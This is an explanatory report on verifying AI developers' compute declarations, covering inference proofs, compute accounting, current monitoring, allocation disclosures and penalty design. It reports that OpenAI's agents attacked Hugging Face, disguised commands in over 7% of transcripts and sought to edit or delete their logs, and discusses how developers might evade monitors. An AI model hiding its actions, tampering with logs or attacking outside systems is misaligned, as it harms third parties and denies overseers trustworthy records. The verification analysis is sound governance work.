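With FlashProve, a single proving GPU would do almost as well as the 100 in the original budget. The number of checks an auditor needs doesn't grow with the number of requests, so the 72-times overhead would apply only to a sample. A provider with ten million requests a day could prove 9,300 of them on one H100, whereas proving every request would multiply its computing costs.

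An auditor with 930,000 valid proofs a day would have less reason to worry about sample size than about requests missing from the list or a software flaw that lets false proofs pass.

### Inference first, training later?

Proofs for inference are now well ahead of proofs for training. FlashProve works on a model with 400 billion parameters, while the designers of the most ambitious scheme for proving training runs think a working version is about three years away. A regulator, or states that had agreed to slow AI development, could therefore start by verifying inference and add training later.

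Anthropic suggests that its proofs could help verify compliance with "AI pacing requirements", meaning rules on how fast AI development may proceed. Razzaq explains that the proofs could let regulators confirm that hardware is serving inference. A chip that spends an hour answering customers can't spend the same hour training a new model. If a data centre could account for nearly all its capacity with genuine requests, it would have little left for secret training, and inspectors wouldn't need to see training records. Regulators could also check that a provider serves only approved models, which is useful even if nobody can verify how those models were developed.

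But a proof that a certain model wrote an answer doesn't show which chips did the work or how long they took. FlashProve makes its proofs after the answer is produced, and can do so on a different GPU. A provider could serve all its customers efficiently on half its chips, declare that the work had needed all of them, and train a model on the other half. To rule this out, the auditor would need to know how many chips the provider has and how fast they can really process requests.

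Genuine inference can also be part of training, as when a model generates synthetic training data or attempts tasks during reinforcement learning. Each output could pass a check. Reinforcement learning would be hard to hide from an auditor who requires a commitment for every version of a model, because the parameters keep changing during training. But a model can generate training data for another model without any change to its own parameters, so this would look the same to the auditor as serving customers.

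Checking inference first would also leave the most important existing declarations unchecked. The EU's threshold applies to the compute used to train a model, and auditors could learn almost nothing about that figure from even a perfect record of the model's later answers to customers. Under an international agreement, a cheating state could complete a large training run in the years before training checks began.

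A regulator could reduce this risk by making developers commit to their training records from the start, even if checking those records is still expensive. Publishing fingerprints of the records costs very little, though developers would also have to store the records themselves until better tests exist. Inference checks could begin in the meantime. Waiting for training proofs before asking for any records would be much worse, because a developer first asked in 2029 for a checkpoint from 2026 may have already deleted it.

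## Can auditors find compute that was left out or misclassified?

Random checks of training and inference can't find a job that the developer left off its list. To do that, the auditor needs a second record that the developer doesn't control, such as a count of the chips and a measurement of how busy they were.

A rollup posts its transactions to Ethereum, so anyone who left one out when computing the final state would get a visibly different result. But there is no public list of an AI developer's computing jobs.

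### A false declaration that passes every check

Suppose a developer uses 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP on a model but declares 0.9 × 10²⁵, which is under the EU threshold. The European Commission allows a 30% error, which would cover a true figure of up to 1.17 × 10²⁵, so an honest estimate can't explain the gap. The developer used the missing 0.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to generate synthetic training data, and the Commission generally counts compute used for this. On H100 chips at half their peak speed, generating the data took about 3.4 million GPU-hours, compared with 5.1 million for training. The developer gives the auditor a genuine transcript of the training run and says the synthetic text came from the web.

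The auditor re-runs 300 segments of the training, and they all match. Re-running the whole transcript would cost about $10 million and would also find nothing wrong, because the training happened as declared. The formula 6 × P × D also gives 0.9 × 10²⁵, because it covers only the training.

The Commission's hardware formula is a better check. If the developer used 10,000 H100s on the model for 35 days, the total is 8.4 million GPU-hours, or 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 50% of peak speed. But the developer could reply that the chips averaged only 30% of peak speed, which would lower the result to 0.9 × 10²⁵, or that they stood idle for two of the five weeks. To test these claims, the auditor has to know what the chips were doing.

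### Compute accounting

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe a method called compute accounting. A data centre keeps a register of what its chips did, and an auditor tests whether the register is correct. The data centre then has to show that too few chip-hours are left over for a violation:

chips × hours = confirmed work + confirmed idle time + unexplained time

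Inspectors could start visiting data centres immediately. They would count the chips at each one and install cameras to make sure that none are removed. This requires no new technology, but the operator has to let them in.

The accounts have to cover short periods and single clusters. In the example, the missing 3.4 million GPU-hours are 40% of the cluster's capacity over 35 days. In the annual accounts of a company with 100,000 H100s, they would be only 0.4% of capacity. If that company reported its chips as idle 7% of the time, that would be 61 million idle hours, 18 times the missing amount.

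The UN advisory brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount and allocation of compute among the things that can be verified now or in the near future. In *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (2026), a non-expert's review of the field, David (in Somerville) says the technical tools aren't ready to deploy. Scher and Thiergart also think most of the methods they describe need years of research. Both views can be right, since inspectors can count chips today but can't yet get a trustworthy account of what the chips did.

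Scher and Thiergart also suggest limiting what chips can do, which would leave less to measure. For example, a group of 128 chips could have fast connections to each other but only a slow connection to the outside. The slow connection could carry the text of users' requests and answers, but not the much larger updates that chips exchange when thousands of them train one model. Inspectors could check the cables without seeing any code. The slow connection would make a large training run very inefficient, but it wouldn't stop the developer in the earlier example from generating synthetic data, which is a form of inference.

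### Known data centres and hidden ones

Baker and colleagues set two tasks for finding undeclared compute, accounting for known data centres and ruling out hidden ones (or large, scattered collections of chips). These tasks require different evidence. If the developer in the example generated its data in the declared cluster, an auditor could find the missing hours through compute accounting. If the developer used chips that the auditor didn't know about, the declared cluster's accounts would still balance.

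In known data centres, the chips themselves could keep the records. A security feature called secure boot allows a chip to run only approved system software, and that software could sign a certificate for every job. Baker and colleagues outline a way to stop the operator from deleting certificates or failing to create them, which would give the auditor a complete list to sample from. They doubt that today's chips are secure enough. By Intel's count, researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in related security technologies from the chipmakers Intel and AMD. Fixing a flaw in the hardware could mean replacing millions of expensive chips.

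Finding hidden data centres requires different methods from checking declared ones. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips from the factory to searching for buildings, because only a few companies make the chips and many small data centres could train a model together. Baker and colleagues discuss chips that slow down unless they regularly receive approval to continue. A hidden data centre full of such chips would soon become useless. But whoever gave the approval could also switch off legitimate data centres, and nobody has shown that this mechanism would withstand a determined attempt to break it.

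A company is more likely to rent undeclared chips than to build a secret data centre. In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist study developers who split or modify their workloads to avoid regulation. They are fairly optimistic that cloud providers could detect this. But each provider sees only its own share of a job, so a regulator would have to combine several providers' records and work out which customers were acting for the same developer.

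### A sealed record of network traffic

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose recording everything that enters or leaves a data centre. Their system would work like this:

1. A device on every cable to the outside world copies the traffic, fingerprints it, and notes the time.
2. The auditor receives only the fingerprints, while the developer stores the traffic itself.
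3. Later, the auditor picks some of the fingerprints. The developer must put the matching traffic into a secure facility, which tests whether the declared jobs would have produced it.

The auditor then has something close to what a rollup provides, a complete list that the declarer didn't write. If a developer left a message out of its records, it couldn't produce that message when the auditor picked the message's fingerprint.

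Neither side has to trust the other's electronics. A passive optical splitter in the fibre copies everything sent to the auditor, so the developer can confirm that only fingerprints leave. The device also evens out the timing of messages and overwrites unused or arbitrary parts of their headers, where a developer could hide information. Some of the replacement values must be random. To generate them, each side commits to a number before either reveals one, so neither can choose the outcome.

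Cankaya and colleagues have designed this device but not built it. They expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. The design relies on guards or cameras to stop anyone from running an extra cable or setting up a secret transmitter.

Recording traffic at the boundary is meant to keep a secret job's results from getting out, though it doesn't prevent the job from running. It works well if the result is a model, because a hidden channel carrying a kilobyte a second would need more than 25 years to smuggle out one copy of Llama 3.1 405B.

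In the example of the understated declaration, however, the product is the declared model, which the developer may openly move out of the data centre. Auditors can still use the traffic record to catch the lie, because text from the web must appear in the incoming traffic. If it doesn't, the developer probably generated it inside the data centre. But if the developer generated the text in another data centre, it would arrive like any other data, and the record would show nothing wrong.

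Cankaya and colleagues leave undeclared data centres out of their design. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* is a draft design for a similar system. One reader objected that this system would fail if a government and its companies could build data centres without the other side knowing. The designer agreed that this was a very important problem and expected the solutions to be more political than technical.

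### Measuring the current

Electricity use provides another record. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) measured the current flowing into a GPU with a Rogowski coil, a loop around the cable that senses current without touching the wire. The 23.4 hours of recordings cover periods when the hardware was idle, training a model or doing inference.

The experiment treated training as prohibited and the other two as permitted. Kimpson fitted a statistical model only to the current from permitted work, so that it would flag anything unfamiliar and an auditor wouldn't need examples of every forbidden job. The model flagged at least 99.9% of the short stretches of recording with training in them, even when Kimpson used five strategies to disguise it.

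In a test of continuous monitoring, hidden training alternated with declared inference on the same hardware. The monitor detected all 188 episodes of training, with a median delay of three seconds. By the sampling formula, this result is still compatible with a miss rate of up to 1.6%, but hidden training would have to run for weeks, giving the monitor many chances to detect it.

False alarms are a bigger problem. The monitor raised one during 8.8 hours of declared work. If every GPU in a data centre with 100,000 of them had its own monitor and the same false-alarm rate, there would be over 11,000 false alarms an hour:

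100,000 / 8.8 ≈ 11,400

A single alarm is also too little data to estimate a rate. The true rate for 100,000 GPUs could plausibly be anywhere from about 300 to 63,000 alarms an hour.

An auditor could ignore most false alarms by looking for alarms that occur together, since a large training run occupies thousands of chips. Suppose the auditor divides the data centre into groups of 1,000 GPUs and investigates only when at least 20 in a group raise an alarm within the same minute. A group would average about two false alarms a minute. If these were independent, 20 at once would practically never happen, whereas training on the whole group would set off nearly all its monitors. But they may well not be independent, because a software update or a new model would change the current of every GPU that used it at the same moment, and someone would have to investigate each time.

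The monitor depends heavily on the original recording of permitted work. When Kimpson left idle time out of that recording, the alarm was on for 99.97% of declared idle time, so an auditor would notice the mistake at once. A dishonest recording is much more dangerous, because if the operator trains a model while the auditor records supposedly permitted work, the monitor can learn to treat training as normal and raise no alarms when it happens later. The auditor could make this harder by choosing which jobs run during the recording and repeating some of them on trusted chips.

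Scher and Thiergart thought that a state could probably defeat attempts to classify jobs by their power use, but they were more hopeful if inspectors had temporary access to the code and could label their measurements correctly. Kimpson's results support that hope. They are less informative about whether a state could defeat classification, since it could spend years looking for a strategy beyond the five Kimpson tested.

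A monitor like Kimpson's would not flag the developer for generating synthetic data, since that is inference, but it could disprove the claim that the chips were idle. Kimpson's monitor raised alarms when idle time was missing from the recording, which shows that it could tell an idle GPU from one doing inference. The auditor would then know that the cluster had done two weeks of undeclared work, though not what the work was for.

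### Disclosing how a company divides its compute

Measurements such as these can help establish how much computing took place. Under some recent proposals, companies would also disclose what it was for. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) suggests that AI companies regularly report how they divide their compute between uses such as AI research, safety research and serving customers, and that independent auditors verify the reports. Lifland's aim is "pacing", or deliberately delaying more capable AI. A company that promised to limit its research could use the reports to show competitors that it had kept its promise.

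An auditor would have to confirm that the compute it can see is divided the way the company claims, and that the company isn't using compute the auditor can't see. Lifland argues that almost any rule on AI development needs both checks, even a rule that doesn't mention compute. For instance, a company required to monitor its AI agents could switch off the monitoring on chips the auditor doesn't know about.

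Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, turn this into a procedure with four steps.

The company first logs every job. Each entry lists the GPU-hours, chip type, time, and person or account responsible. Entries for inference also list the model and token count, and record whether the output feeds into training. Entries for research include the code and datasets, and link to any other jobs or AI agents that the job started. The company keeps inference transcripts unless it has promised a customer not to.

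Next, the company converts the hours on different chips into a common unit, such as H100-hours. AI systems and human reviewers then decide whether each job counts as "capabilities" work, meaning anything that helps make AI more capable, even if it also improves safety. The company also estimates how much compute was idle because of breakdowns, spare machines or equipment it hadn't started using yet.

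The company then publishes the result, perhaps every two weeks. Dean and Larsen give an invented example:

| Use | Share of compute |
|---|---|
| Capabilities research and development | 64% |
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Serving customers, with the output later used in training | 2% |
| Idle | 7% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% |
| Other research and development | 4% |

The report would also explain the method, estimate the error, list any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve, and describe a random sample of perhaps 30 research projects that the company had classified as non-capabilities work. Dean and Larsen want companies to publish it where false statements are punishable. They would start with the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires, then move to financial filings or disclosures under a law written for the purpose. They expect that a chief executive who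 could be liable for the figures would want staff to check them first.

Finally, an outside auditor verifies the report.

Dean and Larsen conclude that this basic version isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a company under a real limit would have strong reasons to get around it. Two of the weaknesses that worry them most are compute outside the company's own systems and capabilities work that the company labels as something else. Both can happen without anyone lying outright, because staff under pressure to meet a target can gradually stretch the categories.

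They estimate that additional auditing measures could keep the error to about 6% even under strong pressure. This is a forecast for an untried system, and they say they published the proposal quickly and aren't very confident in any particular detail.

How much a 6% error matters depends on the rule. In their blog post on the proposal, Dean and Larsen discuss limiting capabilities work to 15% of a company's compute. If the 6% refers to the company's total compute, a company that reported 15% could be using 21%. That is 40% more than the limit allows but far below the 64% in the example, so the limit would still slow capabilities work. The same error would be far too large for enforcing the EU's training threshold. On a fleet of 100,000 H100s, 6% of a year's compute is 53 million GPU-hours, enough for nine training runs at the threshold.

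### What 30 clean projects rule out

Dean and Larsen would choose the 30 projects with probabilities proportional to the compute each used. By the sampling formula, if 9.5% of the compute in the non-capabilities pool were misclassified, all 30 projects would be clean only about 5% of the time. If all 30 are clean, the auditor can therefore conclude with 95% confidence that no more than 9.5% of the pool's compute is misclassified.

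Misclassifying 9.5% of the pool would involve relatively little compute, because the pool is small. A fleet of 100,000 H100s has 33.6 million GPU-hours in two weeks. The pool is 4% of that, or about 1.3 million GPU-hours, and 9.5% of the pool is about 130,000. The samples also add up over time. Twenty-six reports a year would cover 780 projects, and if all were clean, the auditor could rule out a steady misclassification rate above about 0.4%.

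The calculation assumes that readers will recognise a misclassified project from its description. If they recognised only half of such projects, finding none in a sample of 30 would rule out only misclassification rates above 19%. This is a serious concern when the company writes the descriptions. Auditors could reduce it by inspecting the code and datasets of the selected projects, which the log already identifies.

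The sample also covers only research projects. Compute listed as idle or as serving customers presumably has no chance of selection, and those categories can be much larger. In Dean and Larsen's second example, the company has slowed down and uses 20% of its compute for capabilities work and 51% for serving customers. On the same fleet, 51% is about 17 million GPU-hours every two weeks, enough for three training runs at the EU threshold. An auditor would also need to sample customer requests, using the methods for checking inference, and measure whether the chips listed as idle were idle.

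### Is "capabilities research" a fact?

An auditor can establish that a job took 12,400 GPU-hours, but whether the job was capabilities research is often a matter of opinion. An experiment that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may make the model safer, but it also makes the model more useful to customers. The researchers may not know which effect will be larger.

Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, accept that no classification could accurately separate work that will improve capabilities from work that won't. They want a definition that reasonable experts would apply the same way, even if they disagreed about how much a given project had improved capabilities. The simplest definition would count everything an AI company does as capabilities work. That would leave nothing to argue about, but a company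 couldn't keep doing safety research or serving the public while it slowed down.

Westover and Sheffield therefore propose exemptions, and would rather count some harmless work as capabilities research than let capabilities research go uncounted. Jobs that use little compute can go in either category, because they hardly affect the total. Westover and Sheffield would consider dropping the exemptions for narrow safety work or narrow product development if these prove too hard to judge.

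Counting too much compute can also discourage safety work. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) warns that technical ambiguities in what counts as compute create loopholes, but it also calls for accounting rules that don't discourage companies from reducing risks. Under a 15% limit on capabilities work, a company would have to choose between its most profitable research and any safety experiment that counted towards the limit, and it would probably choose the research.

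Companies have begun to publish such figures. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that safety work took about 6% of its AI research and development compute between 13 and 20 July 2026. The estimate covers a single week, and an auditor would want to choose the week. The 6% figure also depends on how broadly Anthropic defines safety work.

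Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to bring in evaluators from several outside organisations to monitor such figures, with access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. That would help with the arithmetic and the records, but access doesn't settle every question of interpretation. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes a review of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The reviewers saw a lot of confidential evidence, but much of it had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic remained very uncertain about it. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't easily form their own view.

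METR's question was harder than a compute auditor's would be, because how much a tool speeds up research depends on what would have happened without it. A classification can depend on things that leave a record, such as whether a job's output went into a training dataset, which Dean and Larsen's log already includes. An auditor could pick a random dataset, trace where its contents came from, and check that the company had classified the jobs that produced them as capabilities work. This would also have a good chance of exposing the synthetic data in the earlier example, since the log would have no entry for the 3.4 million GPU-hours used to generate it.

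An auditor could also check whether a job changed a model's parameters, which team ran it, and whether the resulting model later reached customers. Rules based on these facts would sometimes misclassify a job, but two auditors would usually classify it the same way. If a job still fitted two categories, the auditor could count it as capabilities work, as Westover and Sheffield prefer.

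## Does deterrence survive when a false report is costly to contest?

Ethereum settles a dispute on Arbitrum by running one instruction, and the party with the wrong result loses its bond. No referee can settle a dispute over a compute declaration as decisively. A developer that fails a check can offer another explanation, ask for more time, withhold a file or go to court. If these tactics often work, a developer may gain from lying even when auditors are almost certain to detect it.

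### What it costs to press a finding

Re-execution is the easiest cost to estimate. For a training run at the EU threshold, it ranges from about $34,000 to $2.9 million, depending on how many checkpoints the developer saved. A dispute adds to this cost because a developer that rejects the result will want the failed segments rerun on its own type of chip.

The other burdens of contesting a report are harder to put in dollars. The auditor needs access to a secret model and its training data, which means working on the developer's premises or building a cluster that both sides trust. It also needs people who know the training code well enough to tell a bug from a deception. The developer keeps using the model while they work. An auditor that accuses a developer may have to defend the accusation in court and may lose the developer's business.

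METR's inquiry into the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents used about $400,000 in free OpenAI credits. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) say in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they took no payment from OpenAI, so the figure excludes the cost of their time.

The three of them spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and spoke to nine of its researchers. They had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work, many of them millions of tokens long, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. That was too much to read in six days, so the investigators used the credits to have AI agents of their own analyse it, though they describe these as often unreliable. Their own agents also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, and the investigators couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

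OpenAI controlled much of the inquiry. It set the dates, supplied the datasets and could redact anything that wasn't already public. The investigators could ask for more data but couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked them to look only at events from 7 to 13 July. The formal scope began earlier, on 26 June, but almost all their transcripts date from 7 July or later.

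Wijk and colleagues found OpenAI forthcoming, and they stand by their conclusions. They also say they knew a critical report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. An auditor that depends on a developer's goodwill would face the same pressure.

This was not a compute audit, which would probably involve less reading. But OpenAI was cooperating, and a developer accused of a false declaration might not. At $2 per chip-hour, $400,000 would pay for repeating about 3.6% of a training run at the EU threshold.

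### The penalty needed when findings can fail

The basic deterrence condition assumes that a developer pays the penalty whenever an auditor detects its lie. Let q now stand for the chance that a detected lie actually leads to the penalty, after the developer has contested it. (In the game between a declarer and a challenger, q was the rate of lying.) The chance of paying falls from P to P × q, and lying doesn't pay if:

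P × q × F ≥ (1 − P × q) × G

Here P is still the detection probability, F the penalty and G the gain from the lie. Rearranged, the condition is:

F ≥ G × (1 − P × q) / (P × q)

As before, the penalty has to be larger by G if the developer keeps its gain.

| Detection probability, P | Chance that the finding holds up, q | Penalty needed if the developer forfeits the gain | Penalty needed if it keeps the gain |
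|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1 | 0.05 × G | 1.05 × G |
| 0.95 | 0.6 | 0.75 × G | 1.75 × G |
| 0.95 | 0.3 | 2.5 × G | 3.5 × G |
| 0.99 | 0.3 | 2.4 × G | 3.4 × G |

If a lie is worth $10 million and the developer forfeits that gain when caught, the smallest penalty that deters the lie rises from about $0.5 million to $25 million as q falls from 1 to 0.3. Nobody has measured q for compute declarations, so 0.3 is only an illustration.

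More checks barely lower the penalty needed for deterrence. If 1% of the records are false, raising P from 0.95 to 0.99 takes about 50% more checks and lowers the penalty only to $23.7 million. Even certain detection would leave it at $23.3 million. Raising q from 0.30 to 0.35 would lower it to about $20 million. A regulator whose findings often fail should therefore spend on better evidence before it pays for a larger sample.

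### Findings that nobody pursues

An auditor or regulator may also decide that a finding isn't worth the trouble. If K is the cost of pursuing it and V is what the regulator gains when it holds up, pursuing it pays only if:

q × V > K

If q is 0.3 and K is $400,000, V has to exceed about $1.3 million. A regulator that cared only about recovering its costs would therefore drop any case with a maximum fine of $1 million, and the developer's chance of paying would be zero however many false records the auditor had found.

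A developer can help bring this about by handing over records slowly or in enormous quantities, which raises K, and by offering several technical explanations at once, which lowers q. Suppose it can spend $1 million on lawyers and experts to reduce q from 0.5 to 0.3. That saves it a fifth of the penalty on average, so the spending is worthwhile if the penalty exceeds $5 million.

The law could remove the choice by requiring the auditor to report every failed check and the regulator to investigate each one up to a fixed point. A regulator also has a reason to pursue some cases at a loss, since other developers will notice if it drops them. But under such a law the regulator would have to investigate false alarms too, and would need a budget for them.

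### Why a mismatch is weak evidence of a lie

Suppose 5% of developers lie, and an audit of 300 records catches 95% of them. If one true record in 1,000 fails by accident, 26% of honest developers will also have at least one failure. Out of 1,000 developers, about 48 liars and 246 honest ones would fail the audit. Only 16% of those who failed would have lied, so no court should fine a company on the basis of a failed audit alone.

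Rounding causes many accidental failures, but not all of them. Baker and colleagues give an example with numbers capped at 127, where any larger sum becomes 127. Adding 50 to 127 and then subtracting 50 gives 77, but cancelling the two 50s first gives 127. Two honest machines that add in different orders can therefore disagree by much more than a rounding error.

Hardware faults are a less convincing excuse for failed checks. Baker and colleagues cite studies that found at most about 30 memory errors per billion hours of a device's operation. At that rate, if each GPU counts as one device, a run of 5.6 million GPU-hours has about a 15% chance of even one error. A developer that blames such errors for three failed checks in a sample of 300 is almost certainly wrong.

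Repeating the failed check can distinguish most of these causes. A random memory error won't recur. A rounding difference should shrink or disappear if the auditor uses the same type of chip, software and, for inference, batch of requests. A fabricated record should keep failing. If repetition cleared 99% of the false alarms and none of the lies, only two or three honest developers in the example would still be under suspicion, and any remaining failure would have a 95% chance of being a lie. But the auditor can repeat a check exactly only if the developer recorded the seeds, batches and software versions.

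A false record also doesn't prove that the company lied. In the Hugging Face case, Wijk and colleagues estimate that over 7% of the transcripts contained commands that the AI agents had deliberately disguised, so the record showed a different command from the one they ran. The cases they found were small tests and easy to spot. Agents also looked for ways to edit or delete their logs. The investigators found no case where this worked, but they couldn't rule it out. A developer that lets AI agents run its clusters could therefore blame them for a false compute log, and that explanation might be true.

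Managers may not know what their own staff have done. The remaining risks that Dean and Larsen list for their disclosure scheme include internal conspiracies that the leadership doesn't know about. A rule that punishes only deliberate lies would give executives a reason not to look too closely at the figures they sign.

### From a question to a penalty

Cankaya leaves open what the agreed investigations into a mismatch would involve. Baker and colleagues suggest steps that a verifier could take when its evidence is ambiguous:

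1. Ask for an explanation. Arms-control agreements have used standing commissions of experts for this.
2. Investigate the suspicious cluster, period or team more closely, for instance by checking more of its records at random.
3. Use more intrusive methods. Tests could reveal more than a pass or a fail, and more people could see the records, beginning with the developer's own staff and ending with inspectors who read its code.
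4. In extreme cases, have some or all of the developer's clusters switched off during the investigation.
5. Impose part of the penalty, or impose the whole penalty with some probability.

The second step gives honest developers a reason to keep good records, because sloppy records lead to expensive investigations. Similarly, when a nuclear plant's accounts don't balance, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency have to measure its whole stock again.

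Switching off clusters would stop any violation there, but it would be expensive for an honest developer. At $2 per chip-hour, 100,000 idle chips cost $4.8 million a day, so a two-week pause would cost $67 million, several times the $10 million gain in the example.

Partial penalties are meant to stop a developer from accumulating a large violation from many small, ambiguous ones. They save the cost of a full investigation, but always charging 30% of the penalty deters a risk-neutral developer no more than a 30% chance of the full penalty would. Honest developers with unexplained mismatches would also pay.

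The two sides can also agree in advance how many failures to tolerate, as Cankaya proposes for faults in the monitoring system. With 300 checks and one accidental failure per 1,000 true records, tolerating two failures cuts the share of honest developers investigated from 26% to 0.4%. But the chance of catching a developer with 1% false records falls to 64%. With 600 checks and the same tolerance, that chance rises to 96%, and 2.3% of honest developers are investigated. The extra checks help here because they strengthen the evidence, which raises q.

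A developer can lose customers and investors over a false accusation even if the regulator later withdraws it. A false accusation between states could end the agreement. The regulator should therefore keep a failed check confidential until someone has repeated the check. Dean and Larsen's plan to publish discrepancies that the auditor couldn't resolve is a reasonable next stage, because readers can see a pattern across several reports without anyone having to prove a lie.

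### Legal fines compared with bonds

According to the European Commission's *Article 101* page, the AI Act lets the Commission fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can do so if a provider intentionally or negligently breaks the Act's rules or supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a request. Because negligence is enough, a company that failed to protect its logs could still be fined.

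Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded*, a law firm's chart of penalties, also lists a maximum of €7.5 million or 1% of turnover for false information given to national authorities. That lower maximum shouldn't matter for most declarations of training compute, since providers send those to the Commission.

California's limit is much lower. A large developer whose statement violates SB 53 faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, according to Morrison Foerster's *California enacts AI safety transparency regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025). Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act* explains that the state's attorney general has to seek the penalty. The text archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) exempts false statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. A developer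 could often use that defence for a compute estimate.

Legislators reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million and added the good-faith exemption while the bill was under discussion, according to a California Assembly analysis. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* contrasts the result with an earlier bill, SB 1047, which allowed penalties of up to 10% of the cost of the compute for a first violation and 30% for later ones. At $2 per chip-hour, a training run at California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations costs about $112 million, so those limits would have been roughly $11 million and $34 million. They would also have risen with the size of the run, as a bond should.

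For a company with annual revenue of €10 billion, the largest EU fine would be €300 million. If P is 0.95, q is 0.3 and the company keeps its gain, that fine deters lies worth up to about €85 million, or three days' revenue. If every finding held up (q = 1), it would deter lies worth up to €285 million, or ten days' revenue. California's maximum penalty is less than an hour's revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion a year. At the original values of P and q, that penalty deters lies worth up to $285,000.

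The gain from a false declaration could be much larger. In their post on the proposal, Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that limiting capabilities work to 15% of companies' compute from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion" (a rapid rise in AI capabilities driven by AI research) by a year. A company that secretly ignored the limit might gain many months on rivals that obeyed it. For many companies, releasing three months early would also be worth far more than ten days' revenue.

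If companies wrote Dean and Larsen's fortnightly disclosures into their SB 53 frameworks and each false one counted as a separate violation, a year of false disclosures could cost a company up to $26 million. That is a more serious threat than a single $1 million penalty, but the attorney general would have to win 26 times, or once on a point that covers all 26.

Arbitrum's opening bond was worth about $9 million in October 2024, nine times California's maximum penalty but far less than the EU could fine a large company. So the bond's main advantage over an EU fine is certainty, because the loser has already deposited the money and no official decides whether to collect it. Before fining a provider, the European Commission must send it preliminary findings and hear its reply. The fine must be proportionate, so it may be well below the maximum, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce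 or increase it.

The covert adversary in the earlier calculation also fears losing customers and investors, but its chance of being exposed depends on q too. If the evidence remains ambiguous, the developer can tell its customers that the auditor made a mistake.

### Would other rules close the gap?

A regulator could require a deposit with each declaration. This would help if a developer went bankrupt before paying a fine, and would remove any delay in collecting the money, but it would not make the evidence clearer. If the regulator took the deposit after any failed check, the 26% of honest developers that fail by accident would lose theirs. If it waited for a full investigation, the developer could contest the finding just as it would contest a fine.

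Automatic seizure is more suitable for breaches that leave little to dispute, such as failing to produce a checkpoint that matches the developer's earlier fingerprint or missing the deadline for filing a log. The rules should allow for a small number of lost or damaged files, but no expert has to judge whether a difference comes from rounding. A regulator could seize a deposit for these breaches and use fines for false totals and misclassified work.

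Rules on the burden of proof could have a larger effect. Suppose a developer had to explain any failed check or pay the penalty, and this raised q from 0.3 to 0.6. The penalty needed to deter a $10 million lie would fall from $25 million to about $7.5 million. But if half the honest developers who got a false alarm couldn't explain it, 13% of honest developers would pay the penalty after each audit. The penalty needed would then be closer to $10 million, because honesty would no longer be a reliable way to avoid it.

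Shifting the burden only after repeated failures on the developer's own type of chip would be much fairer. The regulator could also treat a refusal to cooperate as evidence of a violation. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear inspectors can do this, and that an agreement could make non-cooperation itself a violation. The EU can already fine developers who fail to supply a requested document or deny the Commission access to a model for an evaluation, so it doesn't always have to prove what they were hiding.

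Making the loser pay both sides' costs could make matters worse. Suppose a dispute costs the regulator and the developer $400,000 each and q is 0.3. Under the ordinary rule, each side pays its own costs, so the regulator pays $400,000. Under the loser-pays rule, the regulator has a 70% chance of losing and paying $800,000, an average of $560,000. When both sides have equal costs, the loser-pays rule lowers the regulator's average cost, and so encourages it to pursue a finding, only if q is above 0.5. A one-sided rule would work better, with the developer paying the regulator's costs if the finding holds up and each side paying its own otherwise. The regulator's average cost would then fall to $280,000. The regulator should still have to pay the developer's costs if it brought the case in bad faith.

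Licence conditions come closest to what a rollup does. A developer would need approval to release a model above some compute threshold, and wouldn't get it until an auditor had checked the declaration. Delay would then hurt the developer instead of the regulator, so the developer would have a reason to hand over clear records quickly. Neither the AI Act nor SB 53 requires such a licence. Requiring one would also delay honest developers, and a regulator would have to catch developers that falsely declared compute just below the threshold.

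### A week is too short, but records may not last longer

Anyone who disputes a claim on Arbitrum must do so within about 6.4 days. OpenAI and the METR investigators agreed on their inquiry on 29 July and originally planned two days on site. A seven-day window that opened on that date would have closed on 5 August, just as the second visit began. The investigators had only about 285 selected transcripts for the first two visits. OpenAI supplied a broader set of 1,196 for the third visit, in mid-August. The investigators substantially revised their report after each return visit and published it four weeks after the agreement.

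A compute audit with good records could be quick, but a legal case over its findings could easily take years. A regulator can allow for this by leaving an annual declaration open to challenge for several years, which wouldn't hold anything up. Rollups keep their challenge window to about a week because users are waiting for their money.

The records have to survive that long, and they can be lost without anyone deliberately destroying them. On 6 July, while fixing a security problem, OpenAI replaced the software repository its agents had been using to exchange messages. It says this erased all the messages there. The investigators, who arrived three weeks later, saw one transcript from before the change. The transcripts also didn't show when agents had taken each action, and OpenAI said it couldn't reconstruct the timing with the time and compute available.

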